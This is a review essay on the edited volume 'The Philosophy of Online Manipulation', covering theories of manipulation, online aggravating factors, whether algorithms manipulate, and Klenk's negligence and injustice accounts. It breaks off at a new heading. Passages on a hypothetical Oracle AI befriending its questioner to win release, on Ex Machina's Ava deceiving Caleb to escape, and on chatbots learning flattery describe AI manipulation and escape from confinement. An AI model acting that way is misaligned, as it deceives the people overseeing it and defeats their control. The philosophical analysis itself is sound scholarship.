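# The Philosophy of Online Manipulation, edited by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk

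## The book and its first example: what Iago does to Othello

*The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* is a collection of 20 chapters on how websites, apps and algorithms influence people, and on when that influence counts as manipulation. Its editors are Fleur Jongepier, a digital ethicist at Radboud University Nijmegen, and Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. Routledge published the book in 2022, and it is free to read online. After the editors' introduction, it has four parts: concepts and methods (chapters 2 to 6), threats to autonomy, freedom and meaning in life (7 to 13), harms to knowledge, emotion and politics (14 to 18), and law and regulation (19 and 20).

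The book grew out of two research projects. Klenk held a fellowship to study the ethics of social media and had planned an international workshop, while Jongepier was working on algorithms and autonomy. The pandemic prevented the workshop. Jongepier and Klenk say this freed the budget for an open-access book, and the contributors discussed their drafts in ten online sessions instead. The editors had called for chapters for a conceptual half, on what manipulation is, and a normative half, on what is wrong with it, but they dropped this division because most of the contributors wrote about both.

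The editors think the existing debate moved too fast, because writers on digital ethics often simply stipulated that a technology was manipulative and then took it to be wrong for that reason. Either step can be mistaken. A design may be wrong because it coerces people rather than manipulates them, and some designs are merely very annoying. Some manipulation may also be harmless or even welcome.

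Jongepier and Klenk take their standard case of manipulation from Shakespeare's Othello. Iago sets out to make Othello believe that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, which she is not. He poses as an honest friend, drops hints, and plants a handkerchief, Othello's gift to Desdemona, with the man he wants Othello to suspect. Othello believes him and kills her. A modern Iago, Jongepier and Klenk suggest, might arrange for Othello to come across suggestive messages on Desdemona's social media account, or tamper with what the couple say to each other through a voice assistant. They see two reasons for special concern about online manipulation. One is its scale, since people now spend so much of their lives using these systems. The other is that the culprit is hard to find. In the play, Iago's wife Emilia exposes him, and everyone then knows whom to blame and roughly what to feel. Someone who has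 lost an evening to a video site has nobody to expose a culprit, and may not be able to identify one.

### An honest adviser, a gunman and Iago

In *Online manipulation*, the book's second chapter, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) arrange the theories around what they call the demarcation problem, the task of distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion. An honest adviser would persuade Othello by giving him evidence to weigh, while a gunman would coerce him with a threat that left him one sensible option. Iago does neither, and Othello still acts voluntarily, at least in some sense. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom the editors quote, writes that manipulation "influences choice without quite removing it".

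Defining manipulation as any influence other than persuasion or coercion has two problems. Philosophers don't understand persuasion or coercion well enough to exclude them, and the definition covers too much. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions dressing up for a job interview. Good clothes on one afternoon give an employer almost no evidence of what the candidate is like day to day, yet it would be odd to call wearing them manipulation.

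So theorists look for some positive feature. Most use the method of cases, in which they propose conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for manipulation, then look for cases where the definition conflicts with our intuitions. The editors sort the proposals into three families. Outcome views define manipulation by its result, process views by the way the influence works, and norm views by a norm that someone breaks.

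Othello ends the play having killed the person he loved, so harm is a natural place to begin. On the simplest outcome view, manipulation leads people to act against their own interests. Helpful nudges are a problem for this view. A nudge changes how options are laid out, steering people without removing any option, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Some nudges look manipulative even though the people behind them mean to do the customers good. Flattery early in a romance raises the same difficulty. A defender of the view can reply that the influence itself was against the customer's interest, even if the lunch was not, because an argument would have been a better way to influence the choice.

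Two further objections in Jongepier and Klenk are harder to answer. First, coercion also harms people, so harm cannot distinguish Iago from the gunman. Second, the same harm can happen without manipulation. If Othello had found the handkerchief by chance and drawn the same conclusion, Desdemona would still have died, but nobody would have manipulated him.

Other theorists point to a different outcome, the loss of autonomy, or a person's capacity to govern their own choices. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reject this connection and hold that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Tonya, who has decided, on reflection, to leave an abusive partner. When she wavers, a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision, which seems to support her autonomy. One can reply that the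 friend reduced her autonomy a little for the moment and protected more of it for later. But the gunman also reduces autonomy, so a theorist who appeals to loss of autonomy must still explain what kind manipulation takes away that coercion does not.

### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Perhaps, then, the difference lies in how Iago works. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is hidden influence. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person makes decisions. Influence is covert when the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so by trying to work out what was moving them.

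This view answers the demarcation problem neatly. Persuasion and coercion are both open, because an argument or a threat has to reach its audience, whereas Iago's plan would fail if Othello saw it. The view also explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them, a feeling that victims of open threats do not usually report.

The standard counterexample is the open guilt trip, which Jongepier and Klenk take from earlier work by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A mother sighs that of course nobody *has* to visit at Christmas. Her son sees what she is doing, feels guilty anyway, and books the train. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also insists that manipulation is sometimes overt. Susser and colleagues suspect instead that in such cases the manipulator is trying to hide the tactic and failing. In their view, once the target notices the influence, it becomes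 one more consideration, and strictly speaking the manipulation has not succeeded.

That may be right about a clumsy seducer. It is less convincing about the mother, who gets her visit and may not mind whether her son notices. A teenager who nags for a new phone, another of the encyclopedia's examples, doesn't have much to conceal either. The editors also point out that people complain about manipulative adverts, such as those for camping gear that appear after they have watched one outdoor documentary. If manipulation were hidden by definition, the complaint would rest on a conceptual mistake. This argument is weaker, because the viewer could be complaining about an *attempt* at manipulation. A defender of hiddenness might do better to reclassify guilt trips that work as mild coercion, an option the editors mention. But that would blur the border between manipulation and coercion, and the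 view was attractive because it kept that border sharp.

The other process view is that manipulators bypass reason. Iago plays on Othello's jealousy, and jealous people reason badly. The editors challenge this view with a case from Moti Gorin, who also has a chapter in the book. A politician learns that her voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, although she doesn't care about the environment herself. Jongepier and Klenk think that this seems to be manipulation, since she uses the voters purely as instruments. Yet she didn't bypass their reason, because they accepted good arguments for a true conclusion. (One could reply that she is merely insincere, and then the case doesn't count against the view.) Equating manipulation with appeals to emotion doesn't save the view either, because emotions are often the right response to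 the world, as when someone is angry at an injustice.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is doubtful even for Othello. Gorin argues that someone's reason can function properly in a narrow sense, given the information and beliefs the person has, or in a broad sense, given the reasons there really are. Othello asks for proof, gets a planted handkerchief, and concludes from it that his wife is having an affair. His reason fails in the broad sense, since there was no affair. It is much less clear that Iago bypassed it in the narrow sense, because he needed Othello to reason from the false evidence he supplied.

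### Noggle's norms

Robert Noggle's account, which dates from 1996, handles this better. Beliefs, desires and emotions have norms. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. Noggle says that manipulating someone means trying to get them to fall short of those norms. Iago tries to give Othello a false belief and unwarranted jealousy, so he is manipulating Othello whether he works through Othello's reasoning or bypasses it. The relevant norms are those the manipulator accepts for the other person, much as lying depends on what the liar believes is true. Noggle's account can also separate good appeals to emotion from bad ones. It allows making someone as afraid as the danger warrants, but counts making them more afraid than that as manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account of manipulation, though he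 rejects it.

The main difficulty for Noggle's account is emotional pressure. Suppose a man lets his partner know that he will sulk for a week unless she cancels her evening out. She correctly believes him, and the prospect of the sulk is a good reason to stay at home, which he relies on her seeing. She violates no norm of belief or emotion, yet emotional blackmail is a clear case of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's 2025 version defines manipulation as inducing a mistake, and counts giving in to pressure as a mistake because the target acts against her better judgement. This fits people who give in and despise themselves for it, but not a partner who calmly decides that the evening out is not worth a week of sulking. Noggle would have to say that she was not manipulated.

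Barnhill's chapter describes a second awkward consequence of Noggle's definition. During the 2018 congressional elections, Donald Trump's political team ran an advert that combined pictures of a caravan of Central American migrants with clips of Luis Bracamontes, a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. Many commentators called it racist and inflammatory. But if the people who made it sincerely thought the fear it stirred up was appropriate, then by Noggle's definition they did not manipulate anyone. Barnhill notes that some people will see the advert as a paradigm of manipulation.

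More generally, Jongepier and Klenk question the assumption that manipulators want their targets to go wrong. Many probably do not care either way, and Klenk's own theory, which treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, starts from that idea.

### Two open questions and an assumption

The chapter leaves open whether "manipulation" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The editors' example is "kind", which describes how someone treats people and also expresses approval. If manipulation is a thick concept, anyone who calls Iago a manipulator is already criticising him. Even then, manipulation might sometimes be justified, because other considerations could outweigh the wrong.

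Wood gives the two main arguments against treating manipulation as a thick concept. In the first, a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and we might well applaud him for it. The second is that calling social media manipulative seems to explain what is wrong with it, and would explain much less if "manipulative" already meant a bad way of influencing people. This second argument shows less than it appears to, because "cruel" is surely a thick concept, yet calling an act cruel still helps explain why it was wrong by identifying what sort of wrong it was. Later work has nonetheless moved in Wood's direction. Cohen (2025) argues in a book-length theory that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. The editors pragmatically suggest granting that the concept is not strictly thick, adding that manipulation is bad most of the time, and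 continuing the inquiry on that basis.

The other open question is whether manipulation needs intentions. Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or even realising it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that people do not manipulate by accident. Jongepier and Klenk distinguish a general intentionality requirement, that only something capable of intentions can manipulate, from a specific one, that the manipulator must also have an intention with a particular content, such as Noggle's intention to make someone violate a norm. The specific requirement is easier to doubt. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly being manipulative even though she has no conscious aim of making them feel that way. The general requirement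 matters more for a book about technology. If it holds and software has no intentions, an algorithm can at most be a tool that a human manipulator uses.

The editors think this debate rests on an "anti-pluralist" assumption that exactly one account of manipulation must be right. The assumption makes sense, since it would be odd if one act were manipulation because it was hidden and another because it exerted pressure, with nothing in common between them. But the counterexamples depend on it, because an open guilt trip refutes the hidden-influence view only if that view has to cover every case. The editors also raise the possibility that "manipulation" works like "mountain", a word with clear central cases but no exact boundary, which geologists can use without first settling where hills end.

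### Barnhill's advice

In chapter 3, *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*, Barnhill draws a more drastic conclusion. After working through the rival definitions, she doubts that philosophers will ever agree on one, or that it would help much if they did. She thinks it matters more in practice whether an influence is problematic, in what way, and who should do something about it. Insisting on a definition first can do harm. If we defined manipulation as hidden influence, an advert that openly stoked racist fear would not count, and it might drop out of the discussion just because a journalist had called it manipulation.

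Barnhill proposes that when people call an online influence manipulative, we should first ask which feature of it bothers them. It may be covert, include false claims or true ones chosen to mislead, play on a weakness, or provoke an emotion that does not suit the facts. We should then ask whether that feature is objectionable in the situation at hand. Barnhill also wants philosophers to look beyond individuals. When fake accounts make a candidate seem more popular than she is, her apparent popularity may win her real supporters. Part of the worry is about the effect on public opinion as a whole, which theories based on one man manipulating another, as Iago does Othello, barely address.

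This advice is sensible, but somebody has to go on producing definitions of manipulation. Barnhill admits that she takes her list of questions largely from the definitions she asks us not to get bogged down in. Legislators also need a definition if they are to prohibit manipulation, although a rough one may be enough. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped introduce the idea of nudging, has since proposed a legal right against manipulation based on a rough definition.

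### What makes it worse online

The second half of chapter 2 is closer to Barnhill's approach. Jongepier and Klenk list aggravating factors rather than asking which technologies are manipulative. These factors make manipulation more effective, more harmful, or harder to avoid or contest.

Personalisation comes first. Iago succeeds partly because he knows Othello well, and online services can know their users well too. Susser and colleagues cite internal Facebook documents, which an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017, on the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure, "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target adverts. The editors caution that the strongest claims about the power of personal profiles come from the firms that sell those profiles, that the research supports more modest claims, and that old-fashioned propaganda swayed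 whole populations without any personalisation.

Opacity makes people easier to manipulate, even if being hidden isn't part of the definition of manipulation. Sunstein opens *Manipulation* with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether their emotions would change. Disclosure only partly solves the problem. The editors point out that people can know a platform is trying to steer them and still lose sight of it while scrolling.

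They treat that absorption as a separate factor, which they call flow. Their example is a runner so used to her smartwatch that she forgets she is running with "a tiny for-profit organization clutched to one's wrist". Some designers have experimented with friction, small interruptions that give people a moment to ask whether they really want another video.

The fourth is lack of user control. Someone whose YouTube recommendations have narrowed to a single political outlook can do little to change them, though the editors suggest that a setting to show the opposite outlook instead is technically quite possible. They add that users who cannot correct their profiles have less accurate ones, which may make these users slightly harder to manipulate.

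None of these features is bad in itself. A care robot for people with dementia may work better for being smooth to use and somewhat opaque. In the editors' view, how much to worry depends on an organisation's moral compass, by which they mean its values, its business model and how it reacts when something goes wrong. The same smooth, opaque design should worry us less in a non-profit app for tracking menstrual cycles than in a tool run by Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. This is the least developed part of the chapter. Jongepier and Klenk concede that a moral compass is notoriously hard to judge and tends to shift as a company grows. Several of the clues they offer, such as the organisation's website and its ethics committee, are ones that a manipulator like Iago would take care to get right.

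The editors acknowledge that many contributors have no settled view of what manipulation is, and that the volume offers no single theory of it. They also call the book "relatively light on the 'what now?' question", with two chapters that deal directly with regulation and scattered remarks elsewhere. They write that a second volume would be interdisciplinary from the start and say more about what to do.

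## The advertising algorithm: can a machine manipulate people?

When someone opens Facebook, a cluster of machine-learning programs picks the adverts for her news feed. They estimate how likely she is to click on each advert, and weigh this against the advertiser's bid and what Facebook would earn from the click. An advert may leave her wanting shoes she can't afford, or believing that a new diet will work when none has before. Nobody at Facebook picked that advert for her, and the advertiser probably doesn't know who she is.

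In *Manipulative Machines*, the book's fifth chapter, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) ask whether an advertising algorithm can itself be a manipulator, and not just a tool that people use to manipulate. They pair it with an imagined case from the literature on superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than any human. An "Oracle AI" is a superintelligence that can only answer questions, so that people can use its knowledge without setting it free. But by answering like a friend, the Oracle could get its questioner to grow fond of it, want it to be free, and neglect the good reasons she knows for keeping it locked up.

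Writers on superintelligence readily call this manipulation. Whether they are right depends on whether manipulation requires a particular state of mind or only a particular effect.

### Baron and Manne on motives

Marcia Baron thinks that manipulation requires a *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind. A manipulator intends to get another person to do something and has too little concern for that person as an agent, though she need not think of what she is doing as manipulation. Kate Manne relaxes the first condition further. She thinks the intention can be unconscious, or perhaps only a motive, which is how Joan can manipulate her relatives with presents. But even Joan wants something. If the advertising algorithm doesn't, it isn't a manipulator on either account, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether any machine could have intentions.

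Pepp and colleagues look for an answer that doesn't depend on settling that argument. Some definitions describe only what happens to the target. In earlier work, Anne Barnhill defined manipulation as directly influencing someone so that her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her interest. She left open whether the influence has to be intended. Allen Wood goes further and accepts "manipulation without a manipulator". He thinks the free market and the institution of advertising, though neither has a mind, manipulate people by disrupting their ability to choose in ways they would endorse on reflection.

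By these definitions the algorithm manipulates the woman who wants the shoes, and the Oracle manipulates its questioner. Unfortunately, so do many other things.

### The streak of mud

Jane has been superstitious about cracks in the pavement since she learned a childhood rhyme about them. One day she mistakes an unusually thin, straight streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step around it, and an unwarranted fear. Its effect on her meets every condition in Barnhill's definition of manipulation, yet it seems absurd to say that the mud manipulated her.

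Pepp and colleagues use a second case to answer the objection that mud is simply the wrong sort of thing to manipulate anyone. Daniel has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. When he sees a stranger in a shop who looks like his former partner, he is flooded with longing and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger is a person with intentions, but she hasn't manipulated Daniel either.

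In both cases, the influence plays no part in why the behaviour or feature came about. The mud would have looked the same if nobody had ever feared cracks. So Pepp and colleagues add that a thing's behaviour or feature manipulates someone only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to have that influence on her, or on others relevantly like her. This condition doesn't require an intention, although an intention is one way to meet it. Joan gives extravagant presents partly because such presents make neglectful relatives feel guilty. Advertising jingles have survived partly because they stick in people's heads and make them want things. The algorithm shows this user the shoe advert because she is likely to click on it, and she is likely to click because the advert will affect what she wants.

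The condition handles the mud easily. The algorithm is harder, because much depends on what "that influence" refers to. If it means affecting what the user wants, the algorithm meets the condition. But the influence that made this a candidate for manipulation was more specific: she came to want shoes she *couldn't afford*. The algorithm would have shown her the advert for the same reason if she had been rich and needed shoes. On the stricter reading, the algorithm manipulates only when the defect itself helps produce the click, as when a diet advert does well because desperate people believe things they shouldn't. That result seems sensible, though it is less sweeping than "the Facebook algorithm is a manipulator". It would also make the question partly empirical, because we would have to find out why particular adverts succeed.

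### Loose talk, or a better concept

Pepp and colleagues offer two other strategies for readers who still think that manipulation requires a mind. The first is to treat "manipulative machine" as a loose but useful way of speaking, just as people say that a crime scene suggests a struggle without believing that the scene has a mind. Talking about an algorithm as if it had aims may help people predict what it will do, criticise its developers and work out who is responsible for the harm. Pepp and colleagues suggest that such talk might work for algorithms, whose structure may reflect how their programmers reasoned, but mislead people when applied to a tobacco company.

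The other strategy, which they tentatively prefer, is to redesign the concept. They take the method from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who calls such projects "ameliorative". One asks what people legitimately need the word "manipulation" for, rather than what it already means, and then picks the meaning that best serves that purpose. One such purpose is preventing bad influences. Trying to prevent streaks of mud would be a waste of effort, because each one misleads hardly anybody. A system that keeps a feature because the feature works on people will go on using it, so it is worth identifying. On this approach, the explanatory condition no longer has to match everyone's intuitions about manipulation. It is justified because it helps identify systems that will keep using such features.

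Redefining "manipulation" this way comes close to the stipulating the book's editors complained of, because the word keeps its old associations. People who hear that an algorithm manipulates them will probably imagine something like Iago and feel the resentment he deserves. Pepp and colleagues can answer that their definition still includes harm to the user's thinking. That harm justifies objecting to the algorithm, though it doesn't justify resenting it.

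Their most practical argument concerns regulation. If only beings with intentions can manipulate, officials enforcing a law against manipulation must make binding judgements about what someone intended, and such judgements are often wrong. A system's features and effects are easier to check. The argument is fair for software but overstated for law, since courts judge intentions in fraud trials, often from the defendants' emails.

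Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. "Purposefully" sounds like a requirement of intent, but the words "or the effect" weaken it, and the Act's preamble adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also include systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without their makers intending it. The legislators thus came fairly close to what Pepp and colleagues recommend. The ban would still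 not cover most of Facebook's adverts, because being led to buy a pair of shoes, for example, is rarely a significant harm, and the preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

In chapter 4, *Online manipulation and agential risk*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt deny that algorithms manipulate anyone. They say only beings capable of intentional action can manipulate, though such beings sometimes do it unwittingly. Sandis's cats manipulate him when they lure him towards the food bowl. They also have a high-pitched purr that humans find urgent, but they don't choose its pitch. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which makes mice less cautious and so easier for cats to catch, is the furthest from intentional action. Cappuccio and his co-authors compare algorithms to the parasite because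 they think algorithms make manipulation possible but don't manipulate anyone themselves.

Yet they also think that nobody directs the most worrying online manipulation. A recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees, detects what people already respond to and shows them more of it. They respond again, which strengthens the pattern, and other users adjust what they post to suit. This can turn small differences of opinion into hostile camps, although nobody set out to divide anyone and the software doesn't track what the quarrel is about. The process is spread over many people and programs, and no one could predict it by studying any of them separately. Someone with bad intentions can exploit it, but more by spotting a promising rumour and boosting it than by controlling what people do. Even then, that person may have to keep saying what their followers expect.

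It isn't obvious how the two halves of this view fit together. Cappuccio and his co-authors say that the process is intentional "in some important sense", because it consists of things that people do on purpose, such as posting, tagging and clicking. But a person who clicks on an angry video does not intend to make strangers angrier. Baron asked for an intention to get someone to do something, and adding up a million clicks doesn't produce one. They could drop the requirement and adopt the explanatory condition from chapter 5 instead. It would then matter *why* the system promotes divisive posts. If they hold attention because they make people hostile, the hostility helps to explain why users see them, and the system manipulates. If the hostility is only a by-product of showing people what interests them, it doesn't. (The parasite would pass the explanatory test too, presumably, since natural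 selection favoured it for what it does to mice. Whether a mouse has ideals to fall short of is another matter.)

The chapter also argues that regulating the media is necessary but not enough, because the algorithms mostly amplify existing prejudices and tensions. It calls for education and social reform as well, and denies that this amounts to blaming users.

### Manipulation as negligence

Klenk's own theory centres on a version of Baron's second condition, the lack of concern. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the 2021 article in which he argued that manipulation can be overt, he calls manipulation "careless influence". A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there are to do so. Roughly, the manipulator wants you to do something and would have used the same method even if it had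 shown you no reason to do it.

Iago plans everything carefully, but he is careless in Klenk's sense because he doesn't care whether Othello sees what reasons he really has. In chapter 6, Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar wants you to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Noggle's manipulator resembles the liar because he tries to make people go wrong, while Klenk's resembles the bullshitter and would happily use the truth if it worked as well.

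The negligence also concerns only the means. A parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed, and still bribe or frighten the child because explaining takes too long. According to Klenk, that parent manipulates the child, though perhaps permissibly.

This definition does not require manipulation to be hidden. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows how and why they reached her and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts anyway. If manipulation had to be hidden, these adverts would not count as manipulative, because Zaire understands how they work. Klenk thinks this misplaces responsibility, because whether a marketer has acted manipulatively should depend on the marketer. He also worries that if noticing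 manipulation were enough to end it, governments would be tempted to train the public to notice it and leave the firms alone.

The definition is less helpful with the gunman. Klenk allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation that adds force and reduces the victim's agency. But the gunman seems not to fit the definition, since his threat works only if the victim sees that she has a reason to hand over her wallet. Klenk would have to say that the gunman cares about her seeing this reason only because that gets him the wallet. This is a natural reading, and it also covers the man who threatens to sulk, a hard case for Noggle. But then only the force distinguishes the gunman from Iago, and Klenk says little about it.

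The same reading makes the definition very broad. Suppose a shop assistant on commission describes two washing machines accurately because she has found that accuracy sells, but would switch to flattery if it sold more. By Klenk's definition she is manipulating her customers, although they get exactly the information they need. Klenk foresees the objection and accepts that a great many commercial dealings will count as manipulative. He finds this tolerable because "manipulative" need not be a term of criticism. He has since taken a stricter view, saying in an interview with Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum, in *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, that good effects can justify manipulation but that it is "never morally neutral". If so, the shop assistant's conduct needs a justification, and the breadth of the definition is harder to accept.

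### Can a machine be negligent?

Klenk's test for technology is to ask why its makers chose a particular means of influence. The meditation app Headspace sends its users reminders to be mindful. Would the designers have sent them even if the messages had given users no reason to be mindful, simply to keep people using the app? If they would, the reminders are manipulative. (The article prints the opposite answer at this point, but that must be a slip, since it contradicts the definition.)

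This tests the designers, but Klenk once thought that the machines themselves failed automatically. He argued in 2020 that software cannot care about anyone's reasons, so its influence must be manipulative, and in 2021 he still saw a "principled obstacle" to machines influencing people in any other way. In a note to chapter 6 he withdraws the inference. Perhaps neither "manipulative" nor "non-manipulative" applies to a thing that cannot care about reasons. Pepp and colleagues make a similar point in a note on Baron. A rock has no concern for anybody, but calling its concern *insufficient* suggests that it owed us more. Negligence seems to work in the same way, since only someone who is supposed to take care can fail to take it.

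Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, tries to get around this. He now calls the manipulator "indifferent" rather than careless, to avoid suggesting that manipulation is lazy. He also allows indifference to be read in terms of functions instead of attitudes. On that reading, the button that offers the next video is manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, not to reveal reasons, whatever anyone at the company had in mind.

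One of his examples shows why he wants this. Some web tools test two versions of a page on visitors and automatically keep the one that sells more. The winning version may contain a trick, such as a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. The shop owner who used the tool didn't intend to trick anybody, so by Noggle's definition there is no manipulator. Klenk can say that the owner was indifferent to how the page worked, and that the page itself functions manipulatively.

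This brings Klenk's view close to the explanatory condition of chapter 5, since both depend on why an influence is there. But Pepp and colleagues, unlike Klenk, also require that the influence leave the person worse at believing, wanting or feeling. An algorithm that shows someone a useful advert purely because she will click on it therefore manipulates her by Klenk's definition but not by theirs. Their definition seems nearer to what people complain about, but an investigator can apply Klenk's before anyone has been harmed, by looking at what the designers told the system to maximise.

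Klenk applies the idea to a chatbot that gives health advice. Drawing on a user's recent purchases, it writes: "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If the system produces this sentence because shame changes what people eat, then it manipulates, even if the user ends up healthier. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, so Klenk doubts that a filter could detect manipulation from the words alone. He suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to show this user her reasons. Someone would have to work out what that second answer would be, and Klenk admits that the notion of revealing reasons still needs spelling out.

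Other researchers have taken up Klenk's criticisms more readily than his theory. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes in a footnote his counterexamples to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, but replies that many accounts still treat covertness as important. It also defines manipulation as a feature of a model's outputs, though Klenk thinks it can't be found there.

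The most serious difficulty, which Klenk raises himself, is that his definition might make *all* generative AI manipulative and so fail to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The functional reading offers an answer that the 2020 argument lacked. A thermostat's function is to keep a room warm, though it doesn't care about warmth. Similarly, a chatbot's function could be to show people their reasons, even if it doesn't care about them. Whether a given chatbot has that function depends on its training. Klenk wrote in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output to any goal beyond predicting text, and he treated systems tuned for influence as a future problem. But the same article describes developers tuning a model on people's rankings of its answers. A model trained this way answers as it does partly because people liked similar answers, and people like flattery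 as well as information.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, an encyclopedia survey, leaves open how we should judge a chatbot's misleading someone when no human intention accounts for it, and whether a system that only simulates understanding could ever permissibly influence people for their own good. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, follows Pepp and colleagues' recommendation to design the concept for the purpose. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people, and offers new definitions to support them. This double standard might help Klenk with the shop assistant, who could keep selling washing machines as before while a chatbot that did the same had to meet a higher standard. Klenk would then have to explain why indifference is worse in a machine, and the obvious answer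 is scale, since the assistant has only one customer at a time.

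## The android in Ex Machina: Klenk on being manipulated as the result of injustice

In the 2014 film *Ex Machina*, a software engineer named Caleb falls in love with Ava, an android whose creator keeps her locked up. Ava understands what Caleb needs and pretends to love him back. He helps her escape, and she leaves him behind to die. Most viewers would say she manipulated him, but if only something with intentions can manipulate, they can't be sure until they know whether Ava has a mind.

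In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the book's sixth chapter, Klenk sets Ava's mind aside and looks at Caleb. Klenk asks what it takes to be manipulated, whereas philosophers have mostly asked what it takes to manipulate someone. Like many words ending in "-ion", "manipulation" can mean a process or its result, which hides the difference. Manipulative behaviour is what the manipulator does, while manipulated behaviour, as Klenk uses the phrase, includes the influenced person's beliefs, desires, feelings and actions. Manipulators sometimes fail, so there can be manipulative behaviour without manipulated behaviour. Klenk assumes that the converse is possible too, and that people can be manipulated without a manipulator.

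Manipulated behaviour looks like any other behaviour. People fall in love, buy televisions and burst into tears whether or not anyone has manipulated them. Klenk therefore looks for the difference in how the behaviour came about.

### An injustice in the explanation

Klenk holds that behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. He uses "injustice" to mean any violation of someone's rights or entitlements, even a quite minor one. The "because" adds the claim that the injustice makes the behaviour manipulated, not just that manipulation and injustice occur together.

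In Othello's case the injustice is Iago's negligence, as Klenk's other theory defines it. Iago owes it to Othello to care whether Othello sees his own real reasons. Iago doesn't care, and Othello ends up with a false belief and unwarranted rage. Even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, and the belief therefore true, Othello could still complain about how he came to hold it. Klenk argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong with it if Iago turned out to be a cyborg like Ava.

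To show that injustice is necessary for manipulation, Klenk removes it from the story. In his version, Iago is honest, and Othello suspects his wife because of a bad dream or the onset of insanity. The result is tragic, but nobody would say Othello was manipulated. To show that injustice is sufficient, Klenk relies on the original story and ordinary cases like it, and challenges critics to find behaviour that is explained by an injustice but isn't manipulated.

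The account has some attractive results. A nudge might stop a woman who wants to live carbon-neutrally from booking a transatlantic flight. She is no worse off, but Klenk can still count her as manipulated if whoever designed the nudge didn't care about showing her reasons. The account also deals easily with Jane and the streak of mud from chapter 5, since mud doesn't violate anyone's rights.

### The hostage who learned the piano

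Much depends on the words "in the relevant sense". Suppose a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains a piano and not much else. She plays to pass the time and grows to love the piano. The injustice is part of the reason, but she wasn't manipulated into loving it. Klenk takes this case from Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) and adds one about a man who doesn't get the thanks he is owed and becomes acutely aware of wanting them.

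Klenk replies that neither desire depended on the injustice. The man had probably wanted thanks all along. The woman would have come to love the piano in similar circumstances without the injustice, such as a long quarantine in a room with one. In genuine cases of manipulation, the injustice is essential to explaining how the belief or desire arose. Klenk says that a thorough treatment would need a wider discussion of what makes an explanation relevant.

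The test needs that discussion, because it can be used to argue that Othello wasn't manipulated. In the variant from chapter 2, he finds the handkerchief by chance and draws the same conclusion, so Iago's wrongdoing was no more essential to his belief than the kidnapping was to the love of music. Klenk could say that the accident is too different from what happened, since Iago produced the evidence. But the kidnapper also produced the long hours in the cellar. Unless Klenk says which circumstances to hold fixed, we have to decide by asking who seems to have been manipulated, which the account was meant to determine.

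Enoch instead thinks that what someone comes to want must be sensitive to the injustice of the circumstances, and the woman's love of the piano isn't. He admits that this condition doesn't make everything clear, and that often "we know a deviant causal chain when we see it".

The same hostage provides a harder case for both of them. Suppose she comes to hate her kidnapper because he wronged her, and wouldn't hate him otherwise. The injustice directly explains her hatred, yet nobody would call the hatred manipulated. Klenk could exclude it on the ground that she is responding correctly to a good reason. That seems right, but then whether someone is manipulated depends partly on how well she responds to reasons, and injustice is no longer sufficient for manipulation.

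### Vasanti's marriage

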